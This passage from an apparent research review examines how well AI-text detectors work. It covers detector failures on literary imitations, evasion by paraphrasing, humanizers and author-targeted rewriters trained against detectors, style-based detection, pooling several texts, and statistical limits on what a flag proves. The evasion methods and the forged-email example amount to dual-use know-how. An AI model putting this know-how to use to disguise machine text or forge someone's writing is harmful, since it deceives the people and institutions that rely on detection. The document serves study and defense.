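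Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ChatGPT's text in M4, an older general benchmark, but only 0.09 in the worst case, literary imitations by Qwen3-4B. At 0.09, it would score the real author's passage as more machine-like than the imitation in 91 of 100 random pairs. Someone who knew the scores were reversed could swap the verdicts and be right 91% of the time, but people running a detector on an unknown text can't know whether to do this.

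Gao and colleagues call their explanation the feature-inversion trap. A detector relies on some feature that separates human from AI text, such as how varied the wording is. AI text is less varied than human text in general writing, but slightly more varied than the originals in literary imitations, so the same feature leads the detector to the wrong label. They measured this variation by estimating how many independent ways the words in a text vary. In general text, the estimate was 10.0 for human writing and 6.6 for AI writing. In a sample of Austen passages, it was 12.0 for the originals and 13.1 for the imitations.

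They also searched for the feature that reverses most strongly, without deciding in advance what it should be. They ran each text through GPT-2, an old language model, and recorded the long list of numbers it computes internally near the end of processing. Subtracting a human text's list from an AI text's list gives a difference vector. Call this *v*ᴳ for a pair of general texts and *v*ˢ for a pair of personalized texts. A direction *w* in this space is one way of combining the numbers into a single score. The two differences have opposite signs along *w* when the product

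(*w* · *v*ᴳ)(*w* · *v*ˢ)

is negative. The researchers added up this product over many sets of texts and looked for the *w* of length 1 that made the total as low as possible. The total can be written as *w*ᵀ*Aw*, where *A* is a symmetric matrix built from the difference vectors. By a standard result in linear algebra, the answer is the eigenvector of *A* with the smallest eigenvalue.

For example, suppose each text is described by two numbers, with *v*ᴳ = (2, 1) and *v*ˢ = (2, −1). AI text scores higher on the first number in both settings, but on the second number it scores higher in the setting for *v*ᴳ and lower in the setting for *v*ˢ. The matrix *A* is then diagonal, with entries 4 and −1. Its smallest eigenvalue is −1, and the corresponding direction is (0, 1), which picks out the second number.

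Finding such a direction isn't evidence of a trap by itself, because with a single pair of difference vectors the method always finds a reversed direction unless both vectors point exactly the same way, and the vectors for real texts have hundreds of dimensions. The better evidence is that the direction stayed fairly similar when the researchers recomputed it on different samples, and that it was related to detectors' performance. Across 45 sets of texts, the gap between human and AI text along this direction correlated with the AUROC of six of the seven detectors at above 0.77 in absolute value. The correlation for the seventh, Entropy, which uses the scoring model's uncertainty about each next word, was about 0.6 with the opposite sign.

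StyloCheck uses the reversed direction to predict whether a detector will fail on imitations:

1. Take one general human text and one personalized human text, and shuffle their tokens to different degrees, making 800 variants of each.
2. Score all the variants along the reversed direction, and keep the 50 highest and the 50 lowest.
3. Run the detector on these 100 scrambled texts and compute how well it separates the two groups.

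The shuffling destroys the meaning and most of the style, so a detector that still separates the groups must be responding to something related to the reversed feature. We can therefore expect a detector with a high AUROC to get worse on imitations, one with a value near 0.5 to change little, and one with a value below 0.5 to improve.

The paper's abstract reports a correlation of 85% between these predictions and the real changes in performance. The detailed results are weaker, with the correlation exceeding 0.5 in 90% of 100 runs and 0.7 in 78%. Each correlation was also calculated from only seven detectors. The entropy detector did better on the imitations while the other six did worse, and one such outlier can produce a high correlation even if the method can't rank the other six. StyloCheck may still be useful as a warning, but it needs testing on more detectors and on authors whose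 writing wasn't used to find the direction.

### Whether memorized books explain the reversal

The human texts in the literary subset are famous old books, and the detectors' scoring model may have memorized parts of them. Gao and colleagues computed the probabilities with GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Its training data, a public collection called the Pile, includes a large set of Project Gutenberg books. If a page of *Pride and Prejudice* appeared many times in that data, GPT-J will assign high probabilities to the words on it, and a likelihood-based detector will classify the page as machine text. A new continuation in Austen's style was not in the training data, so memorization would not raise its probabilities in the same way.

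The researchers didn't test this explanation, but their results for individual authors are relevant to it. The table shows Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC for each author and model.

| Author | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Dickens | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Plato | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Swift | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Twain | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Dostoyevsky | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
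| Shaw | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Austen has by far the strongest reversal with Llama and Phi-4, and the lowest score with each of the three models. This is consistent with memorization, since her six novels are very widely copied and quoted online. So are the results on the blog subset, where the human texts are obscure posts from 2004 and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC never fell below 0.5. But the blog imitations came from different models and a different method, which could also explain the contrast.

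Memorization can't be the whole explanation. The human passages are the same in all three columns, and GPT-J has memorized them equally well in each, so the large differences between columns must come from the imitations. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three models, may make more odd word choices, to which GPT-J assigns low probability. Memorized classics also can't explain an extreme reversal among the blogs, where a detector called Lastde had an AUROC of 0.07 on GPT-4o's imitations.

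Two effects probably combine to produce this result. Base models don't favor common phrasings the way assistants do, so their imitations are about as unpredictable as human prose. Memorization also makes the famous originals look unusually predictable, so a detector that would otherwise barely separate the two ranks them in reverse. A good test would use human texts written after GPT-J's training and imitations by the same models before fine-tuning. Jeff's emails wouldn't be suitable, because the Pile also contains the Enron archive.

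Until someone runs such a test, the AUROC of 0.09 is poor evidence about imitations of ordinary people. A scoring model is unlikely to have memorized a private person's messages, so its scores may not be reversed for imitations of that person, though the imitations may still be hard to detect.

### Training detectors on imitations

Gao and colleagues report results for trained classifiers in an appendix. After training on the M4 benchmark, a classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model, had an AUROC of 0.999 on general AI text, but 0.53 on the literary imitations and 0.65 on the blogs. A second classifier, DeTeCtive, also did poorly, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. Its average on the literary subset is 0.54 in the summary, while the full results average about 0.69. Neither classifier showed the near-total reversal seen in the likelihood-based detectors. This would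 be expected if memorization caused much of the reversal, since these classifiers don't score texts by how predictable the words are.

When the researchers trained the RoBERTa classifier on literary imitations instead, its AUROC on other passages from that subset rose to 0.9996. The fine-tuned models had evidently left plenty of traces that the classifier could learn from examples. These traces were fairly specific, though, since the retrained classifier scored 0.68 on the blogs, and adding general AI text to its training raised this only to 0.72.

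The literary test was also easy in one respect, because the classifier had trained on the same authors and the same three models. Dawkins and colleagues made the task slightly harder by training and testing on different versions of a model. A classifier trained on tweets from one fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B was 86.4% accurate on more tweets from that version, but accuracy fell to 78.2% when the training tweets came from a version that differed only in how many tweets it was fine-tuned on. Classifiers trained on text from the ordinary models were only about 50% to 56% accurate on text from the fine-tuned ones.

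A detector company could respond by fine-tuning many models on many authors and adding their output to its training data. The detector would still have to recognize imitations of an author it had never seen, written by a model it had never seen. Neither study tested that combination, but detection fell by eight points between two nearly identical models, which suggests that it would be difficult, at least for texts as short as tweets.

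## Paraphrasing and style-transfer rewriting

Rewriting a finished AI text, either to look human in general or to match one person's style, can remove some of the wording that detectors rely on. In tests on short online texts, a specialized detector could still recognize a machine style after general rewriting. When a rewriter was trained to copy particular authors, every detector tested performed close to chance on single texts, but detection recovered when the detectors could combine several texts.

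Suppose an assistant drafts Jeff's loan request as "I hope you're doing well! I was wondering whether you might be able to lend me some money." A humanizer could drop the greeting and make the rest less formal, since it only needs wording that a person might plausibly write. A style-transfer rewriter has to produce something like "Can you lend me the money", because that is how Jeff writes.

### Early paraphrasers and the retrieval defense

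*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, an early rewriting model. It was trained on different English translations of the same foreign novels, matched paragraph by paragraph, so that it learned many ways of wording the same content. DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of texts by GPT-2 XL at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 4.6% after DIPPER's heaviest rewording. Even without rewording, DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of texts by a larger model, OPT-13B, and the three other detectors that worked from the text alone each caught less than 12%.

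Krishna and colleagues proposed a defense that depends on what a text says more than on how it says it. The provider of a model stores everything the model writes. When someone submits a questioned text, software turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vector of every stored text:

score = max over *i* of (*q* · *s*ᵢ) / (|*q*| |*s*ᵢ|),

where *q* is the questioned text and *s*ᵢ is stored text number *i*. The fraction is called cosine similarity, and it equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If *q* is (3, 1), a stored text at (6, 2) scores 1 and one at (1, 3) scores 0.6. A paraphrase should score close to 1 because its meaning has hardly changed, so the software flags anything above a threshold.

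In the experiments, a simpler search for shared words worked even better than the vectors. With one million stored texts and a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 98.3% of the paraphrases of book passages and 90.0% of those of Wikipedia-style text. With 15 million stored texts, it found 97.3% and 80.4%. The Wikipedia result worsened as the database grew, and a popular assistant writes far more than 15 million texts.

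Retrieval also covers only texts that passed through the provider's own service. The Llama copy that forged Jeff's email runs on a private computer, so no provider has a record of the email. The email is also too short for retrieval to work well, since the search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when it was given only about 20 words. A public lookup service would also let anyone submit a text and learn whether some user had received something similar.

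In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) weakened retrieval by running DIPPER repeatedly on its own output. After five rounds, retrieval found fewer than about 60% of the texts. The repeated rewording damaged some texts, and the share that human raters gave one of the top two scores for preserving content fell from 70% after one round to 61% after five. The paper also derives a mathematical bound on how well any detector can do.

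They also showed how someone could use retrieval to frame an innocent writer. A malicious teacher could ask an assistant to paraphrase a student's essay, and the provider would store the result. The student's own essay would then match the stored paraphrase. This worked every time in their test, so a match would be weak evidence without proof of which text came first.

### Paraphrasing with a detector's guidance

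Simple paraphrasing can make AI text easier to detect. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B reword 2,000 AI texts. This raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.87 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.77 to 0.88 for RADAR, a classifier trained against a paraphraser, probably because Llama-3-8B wrote more predictable prose than the older models that produced many of the texts. Average perplexity fell from 14.9 to 9.3, while human texts in the same collection averaged 15.0. *Detecting the Machine* reports a similar effect when a small model lightly reworded ChatGPT's answers. Heavier rewording lowered the detectors' scores, but mostly into the uncertain middle of the range.

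Cheng and colleagues then used a detector's score to guide the paraphraser's choice of words. Across eight detectors, including two watermark detectors, this cut the share of AI texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate by an average of 88%. It also worked against detectors that weren't used to guide the paraphraser. Cheng and colleagues suggest that accurate detectors must all learn roughly the same features of human writing, so a text that passes as human on one tends to pass on the rest.

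The average makes the method look somewhat stronger than it is, because several of the detectors were already weak. RADAR caught only 12% of the texts before the attack and 4% afterwards. The detection rate of MAGE, a better classifier, fell from 77% to 14%, which is stronger evidence for the method. Cheng and colleagues did not test any commercial detectors and relied on GPT-4o to rate the quality of the paraphrases.

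### Humanizers and detectors trained on their output

Companies sell humanizers mainly to students. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers for their employer, Pangram. They found that the eight best tools produced fluent text, while the seven worst added invented citations, rows of question marks or nonsensical sentences.

They then trained a detector on the output of the better tools. They humanized both AI and human documents but still labeled the human ones "human". The classifier therefore couldn't tell the two apart by the humanizer's changes and had to find signs of the original author. The table shows the share of AI essays that each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate.

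| Detector | Plain AI essays | Humanized AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94.2% | 28.2% |
| GPTZero | 99.7% | 60.0% |
| Pangram's classifier, no humanized training data | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pangram's classifier, with humanized training data | 100% | 98.3% |

At the default threshold, the extra training raised the share of humanized essays caught from 73% to 97%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 0.27% to 3.4%, or from about 3 to 34 human-written essays in every 1,000. Most of the gain evidently came from flagging more texts of every kind, since the improvement at equal false-positive rates was under three percentage points.

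Masrour and colleagues also attacked their own detector, Pangram, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on humanized texts that had evaded it. The detector still caught 93% of the new model's rewrites. Chakrabarty and colleagues achieved near-total evasion through fine-tuning, but they trained on human prose rather than the machine-written output of humanizers.

Detectors did much worse in a later test. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash either polish 642 published abstracts or write new ones from the articles. They then ran the results through Undetectable AI, a commercial humanizer. More than 96% of the humanized texts passed both Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. Before the texts were humanized, Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. An author who only asked for help with wording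 was therefore much more likely to be flagged than one who had the whole abstract written and humanized.

Detectors are weaker on scientific prose. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Pangram's training policy may also have affected the results. Masrour and colleagues had left the least fluent humanizers, including Undetectable AI, out of the training data because including them raised the false-positive rate.

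The same product scored lowest of 11 tools on a public leaderboard in October 2026. Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the best tool. The texts tested were essays, emails, blog posts and news articles, so the kind of writing may explain the difference from Karr and colleagues' result. The detectors may also have become better at recognizing the product's output.

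Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, used that leaderboard to check whether humanizers preserve facts. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or passage in quotation marks in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the passages in quotation marks were sample phrases that nobody had said, but even when only numbers and names were counted, every tool except one made such a change in at least a fifth of the documents. Tools that were better at evading detectors did not clearly preserve fewer of these details.

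### What experienced readers notice

People who know AI prose well can recognize it even after attempts to disguise it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid five such freelancers to judge 300 nonfiction articles, half of them written by AI. The freelancers' majority vote was wrong about one article. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing judged 60 articles and did about as well as chance, but were confident in their answers.

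In the hardest round, OpenAI's o1-Pro received a guide to the clues the experts had said they looked for, and wrote 30 articles meant to avoid them. This tested disguise during writing rather than paraphrasing, since there was no finished text to reword. The experts' majority vote caught all 30 and flagged none of the 30 human articles. Pangram caught 90%, or 97% in a mode meant for humanized text, while GPTZero caught 47% and Binoculars 7%. An earlier round used paraphrases of articles by GPT-4o, and the majority vote made no errors there either.

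When the telltale words became rarer, the experts turned to other signs. For example, they noticed that the disguised articles used titles such as "Dr." more often than human journalists do. One expert still missed all 30 disguised articles, mostly by taking contractions and slang as proof of a human author. In a vote among five people, the others can outvote a reader who makes such mistakes, but an editor or teacher usually reads alone. The study used professional American journalism and models from 2024, so the result may not hold for short messages or newer systems.

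### Detecting a model's style

The experts' success suggests that rewriting leaves some of the machine's style in place. A style embedding can measure this. Like the vectors in the retrieval defense, it is a list of numbers, but it represents how a text is written instead of what it means. Researchers train a language model on texts by many known authors so that it gives similar vectors to texts by the same person, even on different topics, and dissimilar vectors to texts by different people. The vectors also differ between language models, much as they do between human authors.

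In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (ICML, 2026), Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews tested StyleDetect, a detector of this kind that compares a text's style vector with those of 100 texts known to be machine-written. They tried seven evasion methods on AI-written Reddit comments. StyleDetect's average AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.66 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.70 for Binoculars. The table shows the methods that involve rewriting.

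| Treatment of the AI comments | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Paraphrase by DIPPER | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini with samples of an author's writing | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| TinyStyler, aimed at an author | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The two standard detectors were already poor on untouched comments, which were only about 60 tokens long, so the averages are weaker evidence of evasion than they seem. More importantly, StyleDetect's performance barely changed under most of the attacks.

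StyleDetect also had an advantage, since its 100 examples came from the same model as the text it was classifying. The examples alone can't explain the result, though, because a comparison detector that received the same examples but measured meaning averaged only 0.73. The researchers also tried examples from a different model, using a stricter form of AUROC that counts only thresholds with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Guessing still scores 0.5 on this measure. StyleDetect scored 0.81 to 0.92 with examples from the same model and 0.75 to 0.91 with examples from another one, so the models evidently share much of their style.

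Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that general evasion fails because there is no general human style to imitate. A text can move away from typical machine prose without getting close to how any real person writes. Targeting a specific author isn't enough either, since GPT-4o-mini's own style was as easy to recognize as before when its prompt included samples of the author's writing. This fits the earlier finding that prompting a model to imitate someone leaves its own style largely intact.

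TinyStyler, a small style-transfer model, weakened the style signal, lowering StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87. But it also made the text easier for Binoculars to detect, raising that detector's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92. The rewrites had apparently lost some of the original model's style and gained new statistical patterns.

### Rewriting toward one author

To evade both kinds of detector, Rivera Soto and colleagues first trained a rewriting model to turn machine paraphrases of people's Reddit comments back into the originals, using other comments by the same person as a guide. They then trained it to prefer wordings that a detector designed to recognize its output classified as human. The rewrites could resemble careless human writing. For example, an AI review that called a blender "a game-changer" became one that called it "the best !!!" and misspelled "consistency".

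On single texts from the new rewriter, none of nine detectors did much better than guessing at a low false-positive rate. TinyStyler changed the style but left patterns that Binoculars could find. Another model, which the researchers had optimized against Fast-DetectGPT, evaded that detector but kept a recognizable style. Only the new rewriter suppressed both the detectable patterns and the recognizable style, which may explain the detection results.

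None of the nine detectors was a commercial product such as Pangram or GPTZero. Ameen and colleagues found that author-based rewrites could evade a commercial detector, but that detector was fairly weak. So it is unclear whether a strong commercial classifier would detect the new rewriter's output, especially one trained on examples of that output.

The rewriter also changes the meaning more than ordinary paraphrasing does. On an automatic scale where 1 means identical, its output averaged 0.85 for similarity to the original, compared with 0.93 for paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini and 0.78 for TinyStyler. Such scores can miss serious errors, since changing one number or name hardly affects them, as Wang and colleagues point out. Other style-transfer systems make larger mistakes. In an example from *AuthorMix* (2026), a rewrite in the style of Agatha Christie dropped the mention of Dr. Johnson's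 dictionary and presented his words as the rewriter's own claim.

Rewriting a short text took 5.6 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with about 1.3 seconds for DIPPER, and training took more than a day on eight such processors. Rivera Soto and colleagues hope that these computing demands will limit abuse. The demands might slow down someone who posts millions of comments, but a five-second wait would not deter a person who wants to forge one email.

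### Pooling several texts

A difference too small to see in one text can become clear in the average of many. Suppose a detector's scores for AI texts are on average *d* standard deviations higher than its scores for human texts, and that both follow a bell curve. If the detector averages its scores over *N* independent texts, its AUROC is

Φ(*d* √(*N*/2)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With *d* = 0.3, the AUROC is 0.58 for one text, 0.75 for ten and 0.93 for 50. Averaging leaves the difference between the groups unchanged but shrinks the random variation around it.

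Rivera Soto and colleagues found this pattern. They could detect rewritten blog posts by pooling about five, but rewritten Reddit comments stayed hard to detect until they pooled more than 50. They attribute the difference to the rewriter's training on Reddit, whose informal style suits blogs poorly. In a repeat with text from newer models, the best detector's score on the strict scale rose from 0.59 for one blog post to 0.87 for five and 0.98 for ten, but was only 0.68 for ten Reddit comments.

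Detectors can similarly pool the paragraphs of a long text. When the rewriter processed whole essays at once, detectors needed only two paragraphs to identify them. Against a version of the rewriter adapted to longer texts, the best detector scored only 0.74 even with five paragraphs.

These figures may overstate how well pooling works for judging one person. The test sets contain one text per author, so the pools apparently mixed many people's writing, and their individual quirks averaged out. Someone whose natural style resembles a machine's will score high in every text, so pooling that person's work would strengthen a false accusation instead of correcting it.

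Rivera Soto and colleagues recommend pooling where an institution holds many texts from one source, such as a student's essays, a reviewer's reports or an account's posts. Pooling works best when the source has used the rewriter throughout. A student who used the rewriter for only one essay would be harder to catch, because the essays the student wrote unaided would pull the average back toward human. Drew has a similar problem, with many real emails from Jeff and only one forgery.

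## How much a detector's verdict can prove

A single text by a model that writes almost exactly as people do can't be reliably detected, and some researchers argue from the mathematics of this case that AI text must eventually become undetectable. Today's assistants don't write that much like people, so for now the value of a verdict depends mostly on the detector's error rates and on how common AI text is. If a detector catches most AI texts of a certain kind and rarely flags human ones, its flag is strong evidence of AI writing. A pass is almost no evidence of human writing if the text might come from a model fine-tuned on one author.

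### The argument that detection must fail

The argument needs a measure of how much two kinds of writing differ. Human writing can be treated as a probability distribution, which gives every possible text some chance of appearing, and a model's output as another. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts:

TV = max over sets *A* of |P(AI text is in *A*) − P(human text is in *A*)|.

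The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no texts in common. In the earlier example, a writer used the likeliest of three phrasings 60% of the time and a post-trained model used it 78% of the time. No set of phrasings has a larger difference in probability than these 18 percentage points, so TV is 0.18.

The texts that a detector flags are also a set. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch no more than 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues added up this limit over all thresholds and obtained

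AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For a TV of 0.2, this gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68 on AUROC, but for some pairs of distributions with the same TV even the best possible detector reaches only 0.60. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55.

The prediction that detection will fail combines this bound with three further premises:

1. Better language models write more like people, so TV falls as models improve.
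2. This continues until TV is close to zero.
3. The detector has only one text to judge.

Sadasivan and colleagues used two simple settings to test whether better models come closer to human text. In the first, small neural networks learned artificial three-token sequences, and larger networks matched the true distribution more closely. In the second, the researchers compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on. There are far too many possible texts to count, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The total variation distance (TV) again fell as the models grew.

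Both experiments used models trained only to imitate text. Post-training has other goals and moves a model away from human word frequencies, so a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily write more like a person. Test results can put a lower limit on the distance, because TV is at least the catch rate minus the false-positive rate. Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of fully AI-generated ones. The TV between those collections was therefore about 0.97 or more, over three years after Sadasivan and colleagues made their argument.

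Detectors can fail even when the total variation (TV) distance between human and AI text is large. On literary imitations, likelihood-based detectors did worse than guessing, but Gao and colleagues' retrained classifier had an AUROC of 0.9996. By the bound, the TV distance must have been at least 0.97.

Detectors also can't use some differences in practice. Software chooses a model's tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. Critics of the argument pointed out that TV is therefore close to 1, since a person would almost never write exactly the text that some seed produces. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no feasible program could exploit this without knowing the seed, and proved a nearly identical bound for detectors with realistic computing power.

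### Comparing AI text with one author's writing

The bound also holds when the human distribution is one person's writing. For the forged loan request, the relevant distance is between the model's imitations of Jeff's emails and his real ones.

Knowing the supposed author should make ordinary AI text easier to detect. Human writing is a mixture of many people's writing, and the distance to a mixture is never greater than the average distance to its members. An assistant's usual prose is therefore, on average, at least as far from one person's writing as from everyone's combined. Fine-tuning a model on Jeff's emails reduces this advantage by bringing the model's prose closer to Jeff's.

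If that distance fell to 0.2, a detector that caught 90% of the forgeries would also flag at least 70% of Jeff's real emails. A low false-positive rate in a large test wouldn't rule this out, because Jeff's emails would make up little or none of the test.

No one appears to have measured this distance for a private person's emails. *Beating the Style Detector* (Maier, Zaiss and Bayer, 2026) studied a related case, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 imitated individual authors in 324 writing tasks. On a measure of stylistic similarity, the models closed 71% to 75% of the gap to the level found between texts by the same author. People who edited AI drafts to sound like themselves closed 24%.

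Yet a classifier tested on authors it had not seen in training separated AI from human text with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00. Even the lowest value implies a TV of at least about 0.63. For GPT-5.5, the classifier mostly detected differences in length, which would be easy to remove, but for Opus it detected a real difference in style. A model can evidently come close to an author on average and still leave a recognizable pattern.

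Ponde, Das and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* that, under certain conditions, repeated rewriting guided by human samples brings AI text as close to human writing as one likes. Their main result assumes that every permitted rewrite keeps the meaning and that a single number describes how people choose their wording on every subject, although a real person's style has many more dimensions. They also analyze a rewriting rule learned from examples, which doesn't need the single number, but the proofs describe an idealized process and don't show that any existing tool achieves it.

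### Judging many texts together

The premise that a detector sees only one text is often false. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that a small difference becomes detectable with enough texts. Suppose that 50% of human texts and 70% of AI texts fall into some set *A*, so that TV is 0.2. Among 100 texts from one source, we expect about 50 in *A* if people wrote them and 70 if a machine did, so a count above 60 points to a machine. For *n* independent texts, the distance between the two possible collections is

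TVₙ ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−*n* TV²/2).

With a TV of 0.2, the formula gives about 0.73 for 100 texts and 0.96 for 200. Halving TV quadruples the number of texts needed. The formula's guarantee is cautious, and for fewer than 35 texts the result is negative and therefore uninformative. In the example, counting 100 texts would already catch about 98% of machine sources while flagging about 2% of human ones.

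In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, judging two texts instead of one raised AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Pooling alone would normally achieve less, since averaging two independent scores with bell-curve distributions would give only about 0.81. Rivera Soto and colleagues' results are probably a better guide. In their work, detection took about five rewritten blog posts but more than 50 Reddit comments.

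The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and personalization puts pressure on all of them.

The count assumes that the emails are independent of one another. Suppose *A* is the set of emails whose first sentence has no subject. Half of all human emails might be in *A* because half of all people always write that way and the other half never do. If Jeff always does, all 100 of his real emails would be in *A*, and the count would wrongly give high confidence that a machine wrote them. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent texts, which requires more texts, but in this extreme case no number would be enough because every further email repeats the same fact about Jeff. Sadasivan and colleagues add that sentences within a document are often related, and that a teacher can't reasonably ask for several essays per assignment.

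The best possible detector compares how probable a text is under the machine distribution and under the human one, but nobody knows either distribution exactly. A detector company that has no samples from a private model trained on Jeff's emails may not know which texts belong in the set *A*.

The guarantee of 0.96 from 200 texts applies when all the texts come from one source. If a machine wrote only one text in ten, the distance per text falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and reaching the same guarantee takes 20,000 texts.

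### What a flag proves

When there is only one text to judge, the strength of a flag depends on how much more often the detector flags AI text than human text:

odds of AI after a flag = odds before × (catch rate / false-positive rate).

How much a flag proves depends as much on the share of essays that are AI-written as on the detector. In an example from *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector catches 95% of AI essays and flags 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it correctly flags 95 of them but also flags 495 human essays, so only about 16% of its flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are right.

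Commercial detectors make far fewer false accusations than that, but a test can only put an upper limit on the rate. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test. If its true false-positive rate were 0.6%, it would still flag none about 5% of the time, so the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.6%. Desai and colleagues found no false positives in 9,687 documents, which lowers the limit to about 0.03%.

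The table applies these two limits to 1,000 hypothetical submissions, 100 of them AI-written. It shows the results if the AI texts were all prompted imitations, of which Pangram caught 90%, or all outputs of fine-tuned models, of which it caught 3%.

| False-positive rate | Type of AI text | AI texts flagged, of 100 | Human texts flagged, of 900 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | Prompted imitations | 90 | 5.4 | 94% |
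| 0.6% | Fine-tuned on an author | 3 | 5.4 | 36% |
| 0.03% | Prompted imitations | 90 | 0.27 | 99.7% |
| 0.03% | Fine-tuned on an author | 3 | 0.27 | 92% |

These figures come from different studies, kinds of writing and versions of Pangram, so they illustrate the reasoning but don't predict real results. If the detector catches most of the AI texts, a flag is strong evidence. If it catches only three, most flags may be wrong at the higher false-positive rate, though most would still be right at the lower one.

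The lower limit may not apply everywhere. Desai and colleagues counted only English documents whose human authorship they trusted. On 812 recent news articles that Pangram labeled human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5%, compared with 0.01% on the older documents. Some of the recent articles may have been AI-written, but nobody can check.

An institution can measure a detector's false-positive rate on its own files from before ChatGPT's release. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) did this with application essays, and GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled them "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as well raised GPTZero's false-positive rate about tenfold.

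A second detector can strengthen a flag considerably if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested this on 1.77 million human-written web pages. Binoculars and an open version of Pangram wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes may not be independent for a writer whose style both detectors tend to classify as machine-written.

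### Setting a limit on false accusations

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas propose that institutions first set a policy cap, the highest error rate they will tolerate. If the cap is on false positives, the institution adjusts each detector's threshold until the detector flags no more than that share of human texts, then compares how much AI text each one misses. This makes detectors comparable even though a score of 0.7 means something different in each.

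The researchers used 1,992 human passages from sources such as news, blogs, novels and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. The models kept the content but were told not to copy the wording, so the study did not test personalization. The table shows the range of miss rates across the four models.

| Detector | AI texts missed with a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed with a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
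| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 99.7–99.9% | 99.5–99.8% |

GPTZero missed 100% of AI-written texts when its false-positive rate was capped at 0.5%, because it could meet that cap only by flagging nothing. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every ordinary threshold, presumably because it gave nearly every text an extreme score. With a cap of 1%, it did well.

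Jabarian and Imas also tested passages of under 50 words, closer in length to Jeff's loan request. Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human passages in any genre. It usually missed fewer than 7% of the AI passages, but it missed 22% of the short news items by Claude Opus 4, apparently two out of nine. GPTZero missed up to 44% in the same small group, and Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short. After the researchers ran the full set of AI texts through StealthGPT, a humanizer, Pangram missed at most 5% in any genre, Originality.ai missed up to 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

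A cap's reliability depends on the sample used to set it. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds and measured the errors on the same human passages, so the caps may not hold for new writers. In a sample of this size, their strictest cap, 0.01%, equals a fifth of one passage. Under that cap, Pangram flagged one passage, or 0.05%.

The right cap on the false-positive rate also depends on how much AI text the detector catches. In the example of 1,000 submissions, suppose an institution wants at least 95% of flags to be right. If the detector catches 90 AI texts, a cap of about 0.5% is strict enough. If it catches only three, the cap must be about 0.02%, and showing that a detector meets it would require testing it on roughly 17,000 human texts without a single false flag.

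### What a pass proves

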